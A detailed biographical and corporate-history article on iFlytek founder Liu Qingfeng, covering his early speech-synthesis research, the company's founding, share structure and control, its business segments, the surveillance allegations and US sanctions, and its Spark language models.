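# Liu Qingfeng: career of the iFlytek founder and National People's Congress deputy

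## Student and researcher in the USTC speech laboratory

Liu Qingfeng (刘庆峰, born 1973) is a Chinese engineer and businessman who founded and chairs iFlytek (科大讯飞). The company makes software that turns speech into text and text into speech, and since 2023 it has also released a family of large language models called Spark. It is based in Hefei, the capital of Anhui province, and its shares trade in Shenzhen. Liu has also served as a deputy to the National People's Congress, China's national legislature. He is known mainly for building iFlytek out of a student research group at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC), a Hefei university that belongs to the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

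### From Jing County to a doctorate

Liu grew up in Jing County, in southern Anhui. Much of the published information about his schooling comes from *科大讯飞成立18周年 中国AI产业迎来成年礼*, a celebratory article that the Chinese news site Huanqiu ran in June 2017 for iFlytek's eighteenth anniversary. According to Huanqiu, Liu came first in his county in the entrance examination for senior high school. At 17 he scored 40 points above the admission mark for Tsinghua University in Beijing and had an offer to study automotive engineering there, but cars did not interest him and he chose electronic engineering at USTC instead.

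Huanqiu does not give the year Liu entered USTC, but it can be estimated from his age. He was 34 in March 2008, when iFlytek issued the prospectus for its stock market listing, *首次公开发行股票招股意向书* (2008), and 45 when the *China Daily* published its profile of him, *Liu Qingfeng, scaling AI peaks one after another* (Ma, 2018). Both ages fit a birth in 1973, so he entered USTC in about 1990.

He earned all his degrees at USTC. The official biography in the prospectus lists a doctorate in signal and information processing, the branch of electronic engineering that deals with measuring and transforming signals such as sound. It doesn't date the doctorate, but he held it by March 2008. According to Huanqiu, he received his master's degree before iFlytek was founded in 1999.

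Sources disagree on how far into the doctorate he was by then. Jiang Tao, a senior vice president who has been at iFlytek from the start, told the Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business's *Voice of the People* (2018) that Liu was in the first year of his PhD. Ma has him in the second year. They could both be right if Liu began in the autumn of 1998, though neither source gives a starting date. He would then have been in his first year when the founders registered a first small company in June 1999, and in his second when they registered iFlytek's direct predecessor that December.

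### Wang Renhua's laboratory

Liu's supervisor, Wang Renhua (王仁华), brought him into speech research. Wang was a professor in USTC's department of electronic engineering and information science and ran a laboratory for human-machine speech communication, which Huanqiu dates to the 1980s.

The prospectus credits Wang with more than 20 key state research projects under the eighth, ninth and tenth five-year plans, starting in 1991. It credits Liu with more than ten, starting with the tenth plan in 2001. The laboratory's state projects of the 1990s were therefore Wang's, and Liu worked on them as a student.

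The 863 Program, a state programme for high-technology research named after its starting date, March 1986, provided some of the money for this kind of work. Four senior scientists had proposed it in response to American, European and Japanese technology plans, and it covered fields from biotechnology and space to information and automation. iFlytek lists it among the backers of Chinese speech research, alongside the national natural science fund, an electronics development fund and the five-year plans. The programme's experts also ran competitive evaluations of laboratories' systems, which later became the main evidence for the quality of the USTC work.

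### How a machine read Chinese aloud

In speech synthesis, a machine turns written text into speech. Systems in the 1990s did this in stages, and *A Mandarin text-to-speech system* (Hwang, Chen and Wang, 1996) describes a clear example from Taiwan.

The program began by analysing the text. Written Chinese puts no spaces between words, and many characters have more than one reading, so the program had to identify the words before it could determine their pronunciation. The character 长 is read *zhǎng* in the word for a bank manager and *cháng* when it means "long". Hwang and colleagues used a lexicon of about 80,000 words and a statistical model that labelled each word with its part of speech. The program then worked out the sequence of syllables to pronounce.

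Correct syllables spoken in a flat voice are tiring to listen to. In Mandarin they are also ambiguous, because the pitch movement on a syllable (its tone) helps to tell one word from another. Tones also depend on neighbouring syllables; a speaker raises the first of two consecutive low third tones. The next stage therefore set the rhythm and melody, which linguists call prosody. In *An RNN-Based Prosodic Information Synthesizer for Mandarin Text-to-Speech*, Chen, Hwang and Wang (1998) used a small neural network to produce the values this stage had to supply: a pitch contour and a loudness for each syllable, separate lengths for its opening consonant and for the remainder, and the pauses between syllables. Other groups wrote rules to produce these values.

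In the last stage, the program produced the sound. Hwang and colleagues kept a table of recordings of 411 base syllables (syllables considered apart from their tone). The program fetched the ones it needed and adjusted each to the pitch and length set by the previous stage, using a technique called PSOLA (pitch-synchronous overlap-add). PSOLA cuts a recording into short overlapping pieces, one for each repetition of the voice's wave pattern, and changes the spacing between them. A voice at 200 hertz repeats its pattern every 5 milliseconds, so placing the pieces 4 milliseconds apart raises it to 250 hertz. A 300-millisecond syllable, which had 60 pieces, now needs 75 to last as long, so the program uses some of them twice.

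Chu and Lu (1996) built on the same technique in *A Chinese text-to-speech system with high intelligibility and high naturalness*, using a dictionary of syllables and a dictionary of prosodic rules. They derived the rules from a study of how newsreaders speak. They found that pitch and syllable length matter most in making synthetic Chinese sound natural, ahead of loudness and the way neighbouring syllables run together.

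The USTC laboratory had the same goal. At an international conference that year, Wang, Liu and Tang (1996), in *A new Chinese text-to-speech system with high naturalness*, presented a system with two distinguishing features. One was its set of prosodic rules, which the team drew partly from linguistic knowledge and partly from statistics on a database of standard Chinese speech. The program applied these rules to its stored units as it joined them into a sentence. The other was a log magnitude approximation filter, which shapes a simple source signal until its spectrum resembles that of a voice. This lets the program change the pitch of the source without disturbing the shape of the spectrum. Liu, then about 23, was the second author. The three claimed that their system's speech was "far more natural and intelligible" than that of existing systems. Chu and Lu made much the same claim in their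 title.

### Listening tests and the 1998 contest

Testing such claims required human listeners. Testers distinguished intelligibility, whether a listener can make out the words, from naturalness, how close the voice comes to a human one. They measured naturalness with the mean opinion score (MOS), the average of the marks that a panel of listeners gives a sample, usually from 1 to 5. The score depends on the listeners and the sentences, so scores from different years are only roughly comparable.

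The 863 experts tied their five-point scale to human speakers. iFlytek gives the fixed points as follows:

| Mark | Meaning on the 863 naturalness scale |
|---|---|
| 5.0 | A national broadcaster |
| 4.0 | An ordinary person who speaks clearly and naturally |
| 3.0 | Usable speech that does not put the listener off |

A 3 on this scale was a pass and no more.

In 1998, according to Huanqiu, a USTC team led by Liu won the 863 speech synthesis contest against entrants from Tsinghua and Peking universities. Huanqiu adds that his system was then the only one in China to reach the threshold of practical use. If that meant the experts' own threshold, the system scored about 3.0, but Huanqiu doesn't report any team's score. The scores in iFlytek's prospectus begin with the 4.0 that the company earned in the 863 evaluation of 2004.

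The win is plausible, but the claim of practical use looks generous, because iFlytek dates that step later. The company says synthesis became nearly practical in 2000, when it was good enough to read out times, sums of money and flights. It says even the product it launched in 2001 had only just reached the threshold for practical use.

Liu's own award from the same year is better supported. His official biography records that he won a best student paper award at the first international conference on Chinese speech processing in 1998, the only one given for synthesis.

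### Was it China's first?

Some accounts call Liu the inventor of "China's first Mandarin speech synthesis system". The dates rule this out.

The Institute of Acoustics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences was working on text-to-speech well before Liu. *Study on the naturalness of synthetic speech* (Lu, Qi and Zhang, 1994) reports that over the previous ten years the institute had built a system with a library of sounds, a model of the tones and a basic set of rules. The system could handle an unrestricted vocabulary but did not yet sound natural enough. Work on it began in about 1984, when Liu was ten or eleven. *A Chinese text-to-speech system* (Shi, 1989), presented at a European conference before Liu had started university, describes another. Shi's system is weaker evidence of earlier work, since it read pinyin (Chinese in Latin letters) and not characters, and it may not have come from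 a laboratory in China. The institute's work alone shows that others preceded Liu, and so does the paper he signed in 1996, which measures the USTC system against "existing systems".

The narrower claim that the USTC system was the first in China to sound good enough for people to use might be true. It rests on Huanqiu's account of the 1998 contest, and it concerns a team's work. Wang had set up the research and brought in the state projects. He was first author in 1996, with Difei Tang third, and he is listed ahead of Liu on the provincial and national science prizes that the work won in 2001 and 2002. Liu's role grew over the decade from junior co-author to leader of the contest team, if Huanqiu's account is correct. His biography in the prospectus, where flattery would be expected, does not mention a first system. It credits him with proposing several innovative methods in Chinese speech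 synthesis, which fits the rest of the evidence much better.

### IBM, Microsoft and the fear of foreign control

While the Chinese laboratories were competing to make synthetic speech sound natural, the public's attention was on speech recognition, which turns speech into text. IBM launched its dictation program ViaVoice in 1997. Jiang told CKGSB that it was amazing at the time to speak to a computer and see the words appear. According to iFlytek, ViaVoice handled ordinary text such as news well, but did much worse with speakers and words outside its training data.

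IBM opened a research laboratory in China in 1995 and Microsoft opened one in 1998. Speech was one of the main subjects at both. Intel, Motorola and Toshiba also set up speech centres. iFlytek says that foreign companies held almost the whole market for Chinese speech technology before 2000.

Researchers at Chinese universities worried that foreigners would own the technology Chinese people used to talk to machines. They were also worried because the foreign centres were hiring their students. Jiang recalled graduates of Tsinghua and of the Chinese Academy of Sciences going to work there. Liu told Huanqiu that he could not accept going abroad to do research for such companies, and that he wanted Chinese speech technology in Chinese hands.

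These recollections all come from iFlytek or from admiring profiles, years after the event, and they make a good founding story. The loss of graduates is easy to believe. Foreign control of the market is harder to judge, partly because the market was so small. Jiang remembers recognition accuracy stuck at 80% and sales that failed to take off. In its prospectus, iFlytek concedes that the multinationals treated Chinese-language products as a sideline. It also cites figures from the consultancy CCID that give iFlytek 73.2% of the Chinese synthesis market in 2000, its first full year. A start-up could not have taken that much of the synthesis market so quickly if foreign companies had had a strong hold on it.

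The fear was better founded for speech recognition. When iFlytek began offering telephone companies a recognition product at the end of 2003, it built the product around an engine from Nuance, an American firm.

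## Founding iFlytek in 1999 and listing it in 2008

Liu went into business while he was still a doctoral student. On 9 June 1999, nine individuals and three companies registered a firm in Anhui called Guigu Tianyin (硅谷天音, roughly "Silicon Valley, sound of heaven"), with capital of RMB 3 million. In its 2008 prospectus, iFlytek traces its history to this firm and lists the changes in shareholders since.

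Liu invested RMB 375,000 for 12.5% of the new firm, the largest stake of any individual. Two companies held more. Fujian Guigu, a computer company that probably supplied the first half of the new firm's name, had 29.5%, and USTC's holding company had 14%. Wang Renhua, Liu's supervisor, had 8%.

### The reshuffle of autumn 1999

In October 1999 Liu agreed to buy all the shares held by Fujian Guigu, Xia Lebing and Liao Jieyuan, and most of those held by Huang Hongbin. This brought his stake to 55%.

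He gave up his majority stake within weeks. On 8 November he agreed to transfer 6% of the firm to USTC's holding company and 21% to 20 individuals, none of whom received more than 2%. Wang and Jiang Tao were among them. Liu kept 28%. On the same day a provincial investment company bought 15% from two other founding shareholders.

iFlytek gives no price for any of these transfers, and the timing makes that a real gap. The company's lawyers, 蒋, 张 and 惠 (2007), in *安徽科大讯飞信息科技股份有限公司首次公开发行社会公众股（A 股）并上市之律师工作报告*, date an appraisal of the firm at almost ten times its book value to 10 October. They date an agreement with new investors, based on that appraisal, to the following day. Liu signed his purchases on 10 and 29 October. Without the prices, there is no way to tell whether the people who sold to him shared in the gain.

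The lawyers' list of signatories of 11 October also includes some shareholders who did not acquire their shares until November, so the participants had probably planned the whole reshuffle in advance.

### How RMB 3 million became RMB 29 million

On 30 December 1999, Guigu Tianyin's shareholders and three new investors registered iFlytek's direct predecessor with capital of RMB 60 million. The new investors were Anhui Trust, the Hefei refrigerator maker Meiling and the computer company Hefei Yongxin. Each contributed RMB 10.2 million in cash, and together they received a 51% stake.

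The existing shareholders contributed Guigu Tianyin itself. The appraiser had valued it as follows, as of 30 September:

| RMB million | On the books | Appraised |
|---|---|---|
| Current assets | 2.22 | 2.21 |
| Fixed assets | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Technologies | 0 | 26.41 |
| Other assets | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Debts | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| **Net assets** | **3.04** | **29.44** |

All of the gain came from technologies that the firm had valued at zero on its books. The parties rounded the total down to RMB 29.4 million, which is exactly 49% of RMB 60 million. Liu owned 28% of Guigu Tianyin, so he received 28% of that 49% stake, or 13.72% of the new company.

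If shares had been allocated at book value, with net assets of RMB 3.04 million against RMB 30.6 million in cash, the old shareholders would have received about 9% and Liu about 2.5%.

iFlytek names three technologies. The appraiser put RMB 12.96 million on Changyan 2000 (畅言2000, roughly "speak freely"), RMB 11.68 million on an email system called AnyWhere and RMB 1.78 million on a two-dimensional barcode. Going by the names, only Changyan had to do with speech. If so, slightly more than half of the technology that went into China's best-known speech company was for email and barcodes.

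The lawyers 蒋 and colleagues give a different account, citing a 2003 letter in which the science ministry accepted a value of RMB 26.4 million for the "KD series" of Chinese speech synthesis technology. iFlytek cites the same letter and sum, but applies them to the three technologies. iFlytek's separate figures add up exactly to the appraiser's total, so they are the better guide to what the appraiser valued. It is less clear what the ministry thought it was approving.

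### Flaws that officials cured later

The technologies made up 44% of the new company's capital. Company law at the time limited technology to 20% of capital, with an exception for advanced technology. The science ministry had to examine any share above 35%, and it approved this one in May 2003, more than three years after the company started work.

The founders had skipped other steps too. USTC's holding company belonged to the state, but no state body had confirmed the appraisal until the planning bureau of the Chinese Academy of Sciences did in July 2007. Nobody had notified Guigu Tianyin's creditors or struck the firm off the register, because the founders assumed that the new company would inherit its debts. In August 2007 the provincial registry confirmed that the old firm had ceased to exist on 30 December 1999. By then iFlytek had paid the debts, which came to only about RMB 100,000.

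State-owned shareholders had also sold stakes between 2000 and 2002 without the required valuations, and the provincial and city authorities accepted those sales in July and August 2007. The shareholders voted on 4 August to apply for a stock market listing, so most of this was done to resolve past irregularities for the regulator.

The lawyers concluded that none of the flaws prevented a listing. That seems fair, since they found no creditor or shareholder who had lost money or complained. The approvals settled the legal position, but they are weak evidence that an email system was worth RMB 11.7 million in 1999.

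### Fosun, Legend Capital and Intel

The three cash investors, USTC's holding company and the provincial investment company were all state-owned or state-controlled, and together they held 68% of iFlytek when it was founded. Private and foreign investors put in money over the next two years.

| Investor | Date | Paid (RMB million) | Stake | Price per RMB 1 of capital | Who received the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
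| Fosun | November 2000 | 16.77 | 21.5% | 1.30 | The three cash investors of 1999 |
| Legend Capital | By August 2001 | 25.33 | 11.43% | 3.17 | iFlytek |
| Intel | December 2001 | 4.30 | 2.86% | 2.15 | Hefei Yongxin |

Fosun, a Shanghai conglomerate, became the largest shareholder, but none of its money went to the company. The company did receive money from Legend Capital, which bought new shares. Legend Capital was the venture capital arm of Legend Holdings, the parent of the computer maker Lenovo. A smaller fund, Torch High-Tech, invested RMB 6.33 million on the same terms. Together, Legend Capital and Torch High-Tech brought in slightly more cash than the three investors of 1999.

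Intel's name may have helped iFlytek more than its investment did. Intel bought existing shares at a price about a third lower than Legend had paid a few months earlier. In April 2004, it sold half of them to Liu and half to Wang at the same price it had paid.

The original state investors mostly sold out before the listing. Anhui Trust had transferred half of its original stake to a sister company, which put it up for public auction in May 2006. An iFlytek subsidiary bought the stake for RMB 12.75 million. That December the subsidiary sold it for RMB 13.1 million to an investment company whose 46 owners were mainly iFlytek's middle managers and technical staff. At the listing price the stake was worth about RMB 71 million.

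### A small stake and a large vote

Liu's stake shrank quickly. In December 2000 he sold shares to seven people at face value, while Fosun was paying 30% more, and he ended the year with 10.32% of the company. In 2001, new shares issued to Legend Capital and Torch and a few small trades reduced his stake to 8.43%. He then bought more shares, including half of Intel's, and held 11.96% in late 2004.

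In June 2005 Liu again sold part of his stake, this time to ten people, eight of whom had been shareholders since 1999. They paid RMB 1.68 for each RMB 1 of capital, about half what an outside fund paid that month. Liu seems to have been willing to give up money and ownership to keep the team together. He held 9.47% of iFlytek just before the listing.

By then his influence rested on an agreement signed on 24 July 2003, a few months after he had entered the National People's Congress. The signatories were 14 individual shareholders, including Liu and Wang. The other 13 authorised Liu to vote for them at shareholders' meetings. A signatory who attended in person could vote only with Liu's consent and had to vote the same way as he did; otherwise the vote was void. Liu could also choose the group's candidates for director and senior manager, and any signatory on the board had to vote with him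 there too.

Chinese securities rules call this acting in concert. According to 蒋 and colleagues, the 14 together held 19.24% when they signed, against Fosun's 18.43%. Liu's own 8.43% was now the core of the largest voting block, which led by less than one percentage point. Before the listing, the lead grew to 24.3% for the group against 17.66% for the Fosun side, which had moved its shares to a sister company.

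On this basis, the lawyers named the 14, with Liu as their representative, as the company's actual controller, meaning the party able to direct it, whether or not it owns the most shares. They added that the group included the chairman, the president and most of the core researchers.

The other shareholders held three quarters of the shares and could still have outvoted the group if they had united. The make-up of the board is better evidence of control. Of its 13 members in 2008, the group had nominated three from its own ranks, Wang had nominated all five independent directors, and outside shareholders had chosen only the other five.

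### Losses, speech and other work

iFlytek was losing money when Fosun bought a stake, and the company says it was still losing money at the end of 2001. The earliest profit in the listing documents is RMB 1.06 million in 2004, on revenue of RMB 104 million. The documents give no results for 2002 or 2003, so 2004 may not have been the first profitable year.

Liu and his colleagues kept working on speech technology despite the losses. In 2001 they launched a speech synthesis platform that could serve many callers at once, after Huawei and Intel had tested it. Developers such as Huawei and ZTE licensed the software and built it into telephone enquiry systems. Versions for small devices followed in 2004, starting with car phones. That year iFlytek also tried out a service with China Unicom that let people find a ringback tone by saying the name of a song or singer. iFlytek earned a share of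 the call and download fees.

From 2001 iFlytek also built and maintained computer systems, mainly for schools, telephone companies and public bodies in Anhui. The company concedes that this work had no direct link to speech technology. It took the contracts to get to know potential customers and to supplement its profits while the speech market was young. By 2006 this work brought in most of its revenue.

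| RMB million | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 81.6 | 171.4 | 205.8 |
| Of which system building and maintenance | 38.7 (47%) | 103.1 (60%) | 125.3 (61%) |
| Net profit | 10.0 | 35.1 | 53.5 |
| One-off items, mainly state grants, as a share of net profit | 52% | 20% | 15% |

These figures suggest that iFlytek did not earn its money from speech technology alone, as is usually assumed. They probably understate how much speech contributed to profit, since software costs very little to copy. But in 2005 more than half of the profit came from one-off items, mostly state research money. Growth over the next two years made iFlytek much less dependent on these items.

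### Contests and prizes

The team's technical reputation was stronger than its earnings. In December 2004, experts from the 863 Program compared iFlytek's speech synthesis system with systems from Tsinghua, the Institute of Acoustics and ATR, a Japanese telecommunications laboratory. iFlytek reports that its system came first on every measure and scored 4.0 for naturalness. It says in one place that the system surpassed an ordinary speaker, but on the 863 scale a score of 4.0 means only that it matched one. The company reports a score of 4.3 for its 2006 version.

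iFlytek then entered the Blizzard Challenge, an international contest in English speech synthesis in which teams build voices from the same recordings and listeners rate them. iFlytek says it won in 2006 and 2007, in a field that included Carnegie Mellon, Edinburgh, IBM and Microsoft. If so, these are its most impressive results of the period, because they show that its methods worked for English as well as Chinese.

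iFlytek received a second-class State Science and Technology Progress Award, which it dates to 2003 in its company profile and to 2002 in the biographies of Wang and Liu. Both dates could be right, because the government usually presents a year's awards early the following year. In 2005 its team won an award for a major technological invention in the information industry, which Wang, Liu, Hu Yu and Hu Guoping all list in their biographies.

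### The listing of May 2008

In April 2007 the shareholders turned iFlytek into a joint-stock company with 80.4 million shares. A year later it offered 26.8 million new shares, a quarter of the enlarged total. iFlytek reported at the time that 131 institutions had bid between RMB 7.68 and RMB 18.00 a share. The company and its underwriter set the price at RMB 12.66, or 29.98 times 2007 earnings.

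Members of the public applied for about 2,300 times as many shares as the offer made available to them. The offer raised RMB 339 million, or RMB 314 million after costs. iFlytek had budgeted RMB 273 million for five speech technology projects, including a computerised test of spoken Mandarin and a research centre that would cover several languages but focus on Chinese.

iFlytek's shares began trading in Shenzhen on 12 May 2008. At the offer price, the company was worth RMB 1.36 billion and Liu's 7.6 million shares, now 7.10% of the total, were worth about RMB 96 million. He and the other 13 signatories promised not to sell their shares for three years. Their joint holding had fallen to 18.23%, still larger than the Fosun side's 13.24%.

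### Was Liu the founder?

Liu was one of several founders of iFlytek, though profiles commonly call him the founder. He was the third largest of the twelve shareholders who set up Guigu Tianyin, and public bodies provided most of the capital for the company that followed. Wang Renhua brought the research tradition and was chairman from the start. Liu was president, but iFlytek still named Wang as its legal representative, the person who acts for a company in law, in its listing announcement of May 2008.

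Liu can reasonably be called iFlytek's lead founder because of what he did after June 1999, provided that Wang counts as a founder too. Liu bought out the largest shareholder, spread shares among his colleagues and ran the company as president from its first day. He was always the largest individual shareholder, except for a few months in 2006 when his colleague Wu Xiaoru held a large block before selling most of it on. Of the nine individuals who started Guigu Tianyin, only Liu, Wang, Chen Tao and Wu Xianghui signed the agreement of 2003, and the other three signatories from that group gave their votes to Liu. Wang was Liu's supervisor, 29 years older and the company's chairman, but he accepted the same terms as everyone else.

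## Chairman and controller of iFlytek since 2009

Liu succeeded Wang Renhua as chairman of iFlytek on 13 April 2009, eleven months after the listing. iFlytek's annual report for 2025, *2025年年度报告* (2026), gives this date and lists his current term as running to 9 January 2029. He is also the company's legal representative, a position Wang still held in 2008.

Liu leads the board as chairman, and the president, Wu Xiaoru, heads the management. iFlytek's list of senior managers includes a president but no chief executive, although journalists often call Liu chief executive, as China Daily did in *Applications drive iFlytek's smart tech expansion* (2026).

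Liu was president in 2008, and it is unclear when he left the post. iFlytek gives 10 April 2010 as the start of Wu's service as both president and director, so the date may mark only when he joined the board. In the papers for a share issue in July 2021, iFlytek lists Liu only as chairman, so he had probably given up the presidency by then.

### How a 5% shareholder controls the company

Liu owned 128.3 million shares at the end of 2025, or 5.55% of iFlytek. China Mobile, the state-owned telephone company, owned 10.03%. It became a strategic investor in 2013, when it bought 70 million new shares.

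iFlytek says that it has no controlling shareholder, because no single holder has enough shares to direct it. It does have an actual controller, and it names Liu. He directs far more votes than his own shares carry.

In December 2016, eleven shareholders, including Wang, Wu and Jiang Tao, gave Liu their rights to vote, make proposals and nominate directors. Three more did the same in April 2019. Each grant lasts as long as the person holds shares. USTC's holding company acts in concert with him, and he controls a private company, Anhui Yanzhi (安徽言知), that also owns shares.

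| Holder at the end of 2025 | Shares (million) | Stake | Why Liu can count on the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu Qingfeng | 128.3 | 5.55% | His own |
| Anhui Yanzhi | 57.3 | 2.48% | He controls it |
| USTC's holding company | 52.0 | 2.25% | Acts in concert with him |
| Wang Renhua | 20.6 | 0.89% | Grant of 2016 |
| Wu Xiaoru | 18.3 | 0.79% | Grant of 2016 |
| Jiang Tao | 10.2 | 0.44% | Grant of 2016 |
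| Nie Xiaolin, vice president | 4.9 | 0.21% | Grant of 2019 |
| **Total** | **291.5** | **12.61%** | |
| China Mobile | 231.8 | 10.03% | Independent of him |

The true total is a little higher if the other ten people who gave him their votes still hold shares. Without Anhui Yanzhi, the group in the table would hold 10.13%, barely more than China Mobile's 10.03%.

More than 400,000 shareholders own the rest, and many of the larger blocks belong to index funds, which rarely try to run a company. The board also favours Liu. It had twelve members in July 2026. He and four of his managers hold five of the seats, and China Mobile executives hold two. iFlytek reports that the board voted unanimously at a meeting he chaired that month.

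### The share issues of 2021 and 2026

Liu's stake fell from 7.10% at the listing to 4.40% by July 2021, as the company issued new shares to others. One issue in 2019 raised RMB 2.86 billion after costs.

Liu reversed the decline in July 2021, when iFlytek sold 76.4 million new shares to him and Anhui Yanzhi at RMB 33.38 each. Liu paid RMB 2.35 billion for 70.4 million shares, and Anhui Yanzhi paid RMB 200 million for the other 6 million. The purchase raised his personal stake to 7.31%, and the share of votes that he and USTC's company controlled rose from about 15.8% to 18.56%.

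iFlytek says that the buyers used their own money or funds they had lawfully raised, and that the company lent them nothing. That wording allows for borrowing on any scale. The issue helped both sides: the company received RMB 2.54 billion for working capital, and Liu strengthened his control at a price that the rules let the company set up to 20% below the recent market average.

He has since disposed of about 40 million shares, all before 2025. USTC's company has cut its holding by 31.5 million shares and Wang by 10.6 million. These reductions account for much of the fall in the group's votes since 2021.

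In April 2026 iFlytek issued another 90.2 million shares at RMB 44.33 each. The company reports that 14 investors bought them for RMB 4.0 billion, and that it has assigned RMB 2.4 billion of this to computing power. If Liu bought none, his stake is now 5.34%. At the issue price, his 128.3 million shares were worth about RMB 5.7 billion.

### Is iFlytek state-owned?

iFlytek's ownership figures show nothing close to a state majority, although some accounts call it a state-owned company. Its largest shareholder and USTC's holding company are both state-owned, but together they held only 12.3% at the end of 2025. State investors may hold more through funds. The company names Liu, a private individual, as its controller.

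The label was easier to defend in 2021, when iFlytek described Liu as "one of" its actual controllers and USTC's company as the other, so a state body formally shared control. The 2025 report still mentions USTC's company as acting in concert with him, but its formal entry for the actual controller lists only Liu. He no longer needs USTC's votes to stay ahead of China Mobile, though without them he leads by only about a third of a percentage point.

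iFlytek can fairly be called state-backed. China Mobile was its third-largest customer in 2025, with purchases of RMB 1.13 billion. iFlytek runs a national laboratory and a national engineering centre, receives large state grants and calls itself part of China's "national team" in AI. In April 2025 it told investors that government departments owed most of its unpaid customer bills. At the end of that year, customers owed it RMB 16.3 billion, or 60% of annual revenue.

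### From telephones to classrooms and clinics

iFlytek's two early businesses, speech software for telephone companies and computer systems for local customers, survive as small parts of a much larger company. Services for telephone companies brought in RMB 1.94 billion in 2025, or 7% of revenue. The line that the company now calls information engineering brought in 5%; in 2007, system building and maintenance had accounted for 61%.

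Education is now iFlytek's largest business, with RMB 8.97 billion, or 33% of revenue. It grew out of the same technology as the spoken Mandarin test that iFlytek planned when it listed, since software that recognises speech can also mark it. iFlytek sells scoring systems for spoken English exams, machines that mark homework, classroom screens, and tablets that parents buy for their children. It keeps 55% of education revenue after direct costs, compared with 19% for its open platform, which lets outside developers use its technology.

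iFlytek's health business is better known than its size would suggest. It brought in RMB 858 million in 2025, about 3% of the company's revenue. The health subsidiary dates from May 2016, according to iFlytek's draft prospectus for it. In 2017 its diagnostic assistant, which suggests diagnoses to doctors in small clinics and checks their prescriptions, passed the written part of China's medical licensing exam. Trials began in four counties and one urban district of Anhui in 2018, and by the end of 2025 the assistant was in use in 806 counties and districts. The subsidiary listed in Hong Kong on 30 December 2024, according to iFlytek.

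Liu tends to describe the company's position in these markets generously. He told China Daily in October 2026 that iFlytek had built about 70% of the country's demonstration zones for AI in education and supplied more than 90% of the AI applications in 800 counties' health services. The company's annual report gives its share as 13 of 20 national zones, or 65%, and its health market share as "over 80%". All these figures come from the company, and Liu's later figures may reflect new contracts.

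Revenue has grown about 130-fold since 2007. Profit has done much less well.

| RMB million | 2018 | 2020 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 7,917 | 13,025 | 19,650 | 23,343 | 27,105 |
| Net profit | 542 | 1,364 | 657 | 560 | 839 |
| Net profit without one-off items | 266 | 767 | 118 | 188 | 264 |

Between 2020 and 2025, iFlytek's revenue doubled, but its profit excluding one-off items fell by two thirds, shrinking from 5.9% of revenue to 1.0%. State grants were the largest one-off item in 2025, at RMB 636 million, and had also been the largest in the company's early years. iFlytek attributes its thin profits to spending on research, which took almost 20% of revenue, and on marketing.

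In the first half of 2026, revenue grew by only 6.5%, to RMB 11.62 billion, and the company lost RMB 204 million, according to iFlytek's *2026 年半年度报告摘要* (2026). The slower growth is a worse sign than the loss, because schools and public bodies do most of their buying late in the year. iFlytek also lost money in the first half of 2025 but ended that year in profit.

### Voice collection and the US Entity List

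iFlytek's work for the state has also brought accusations that it helps the police to watch people. In October 2017 Human Rights Watch, a campaign group based in New York, reported that Chinese police were building a national database of voice patterns, which software can use to identify a speaker. The group said that iFlytek had helped the Ministry of Public Security with the database and was working with the authorities on a pilot system to pick out targeted voices in telephone calls. It also said that an iFlytek subsidiary had supplied voice collection systems to police in Anhui and in Xinjiang, the region where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. Human Rights Watch had written to iFlytek for comment and received no answer.

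In October 2019 the US Department of Commerce put iFlytek and 27 other Chinese companies and police bodies on its Entity List. American firms need a licence to export controlled goods to anyone on the list. The department said the 28 were implicated in human rights abuses against Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, including high-technology surveillance. It did not specify what each had done, so Human Rights Watch's account is the more useful guide to iFlytek's role.

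iFlytek responded at the time that the listing would not seriously affect its daily business. Its later statements also concern the effect of the sanctions. When investors asked about American trade policy in April 2025, iFlytek said that the 2019 listing and "extreme pressure" in 2022 had pushed it to bring its research and product development under its own control. It did not discuss Xinjiang or the police. The annual report goes further and says that the United States has listed the company twice. The second occasion is probably October 2022, when Washington tightened its controls on advanced chips.

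iFlytek still sells to the justice system. Software for legal authorities brought in RMB 713 million in 2025, less than 3% of revenue. The examples in the annual report are mostly tools for courts and prosecutors, such as automatic records of hearings and drafts of case documents. They are no evidence either way on whether the company still supplies voice collection systems to the police.

### Spark and Chinese chips

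iFlytek's most ambitious product is its Spark family of language models, first released on 6 May 2023. Because of the sanctions, the company trains them on Chinese chips, mainly Huawei's Ascend 910B. Most developers prefer chips from the American company Nvidia, which have better software.

Running a finished model on Chinese chips is fairly routine, as iFlytek points out, but training one is much harder because thousands of chips must work on the same calculation and constantly exchange results. They stand idle whenever the exchange is slow. iFlytek says that it and Huawei rewrote basic operations for the chips and had them communicate while calculating. By its account, this raised training efficiency from 30–50% of that of Nvidia's A100 chip to at least 85%.

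In April 2025 iFlytek admitted that adapting to Huawei's chips had left its models two to three months behind the leaders. Competitors with Nvidia chips avoid this delay, but iFlytek argued that they would have to start the same work if the United States cut off chip supplies completely, which would give it an advantage. It can already sell Spark to state-owned companies and government departments that want a wholly Chinese system.

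iFlytek has made increasingly bold claims for Spark's quality:

| Date | Model | iFlytek's claim |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Spark X1, upgraded | Matches DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with almost ten times as many parameters |
| November 2025 | Spark X1.5 | Reaches over 95% of the performance of OpenAI's GPT-5 |
| April 2026 | A smaller model with 30 billion parameters | Beats a similar-sized model from Alibaba's Qwen family at coding and agent tasks |

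A model with fewer parameters, the numbers it learns in training, is cheaper to run than a larger model that performs equally well. iFlytek says that customising X1 for a customer takes 16 Huawei chips, compared with 256 for the full DeepSeek model. Customers can check that claim more easily than the one about GPT-5, for which the company names no test. The GPT-5 claim comes right after a count of the languages Spark supports, so it may refer only to performance across languages.

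The company also describes Spark as the only mainstream Chinese model trained entirely on Chinese computing power. It counts a model as mainstream if it ranks in the top ten for app downloads or for market share in public tenders. The claim therefore leaves out any less popular model that may have been trained on Chinese chips.

Liu himself was more modest in his October 2026 interview with China Daily, where he acknowledged that the United States still led in computing infrastructure and in the ability to push models to their limits. He presented iFlytek as a second option for foreign governments and developers, with its strength in practical applications. His description is more believable than near-parity with the best American models, and it fits the company's own account of its delays. Foreign sales more than tripled in 2025 but still made up only 1.9% of revenue.

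iFlytek had planned to release a flagship model that month, trained on Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chip and equal to the most advanced models in the industry. At its developer festival, which opened on 22 October, Liu presented Spark-X2.6. In its press release, iFlytek (2026) highlights the model's combination of on-device and cloud computing, and mentions neither the chip nor any comparison with other models.

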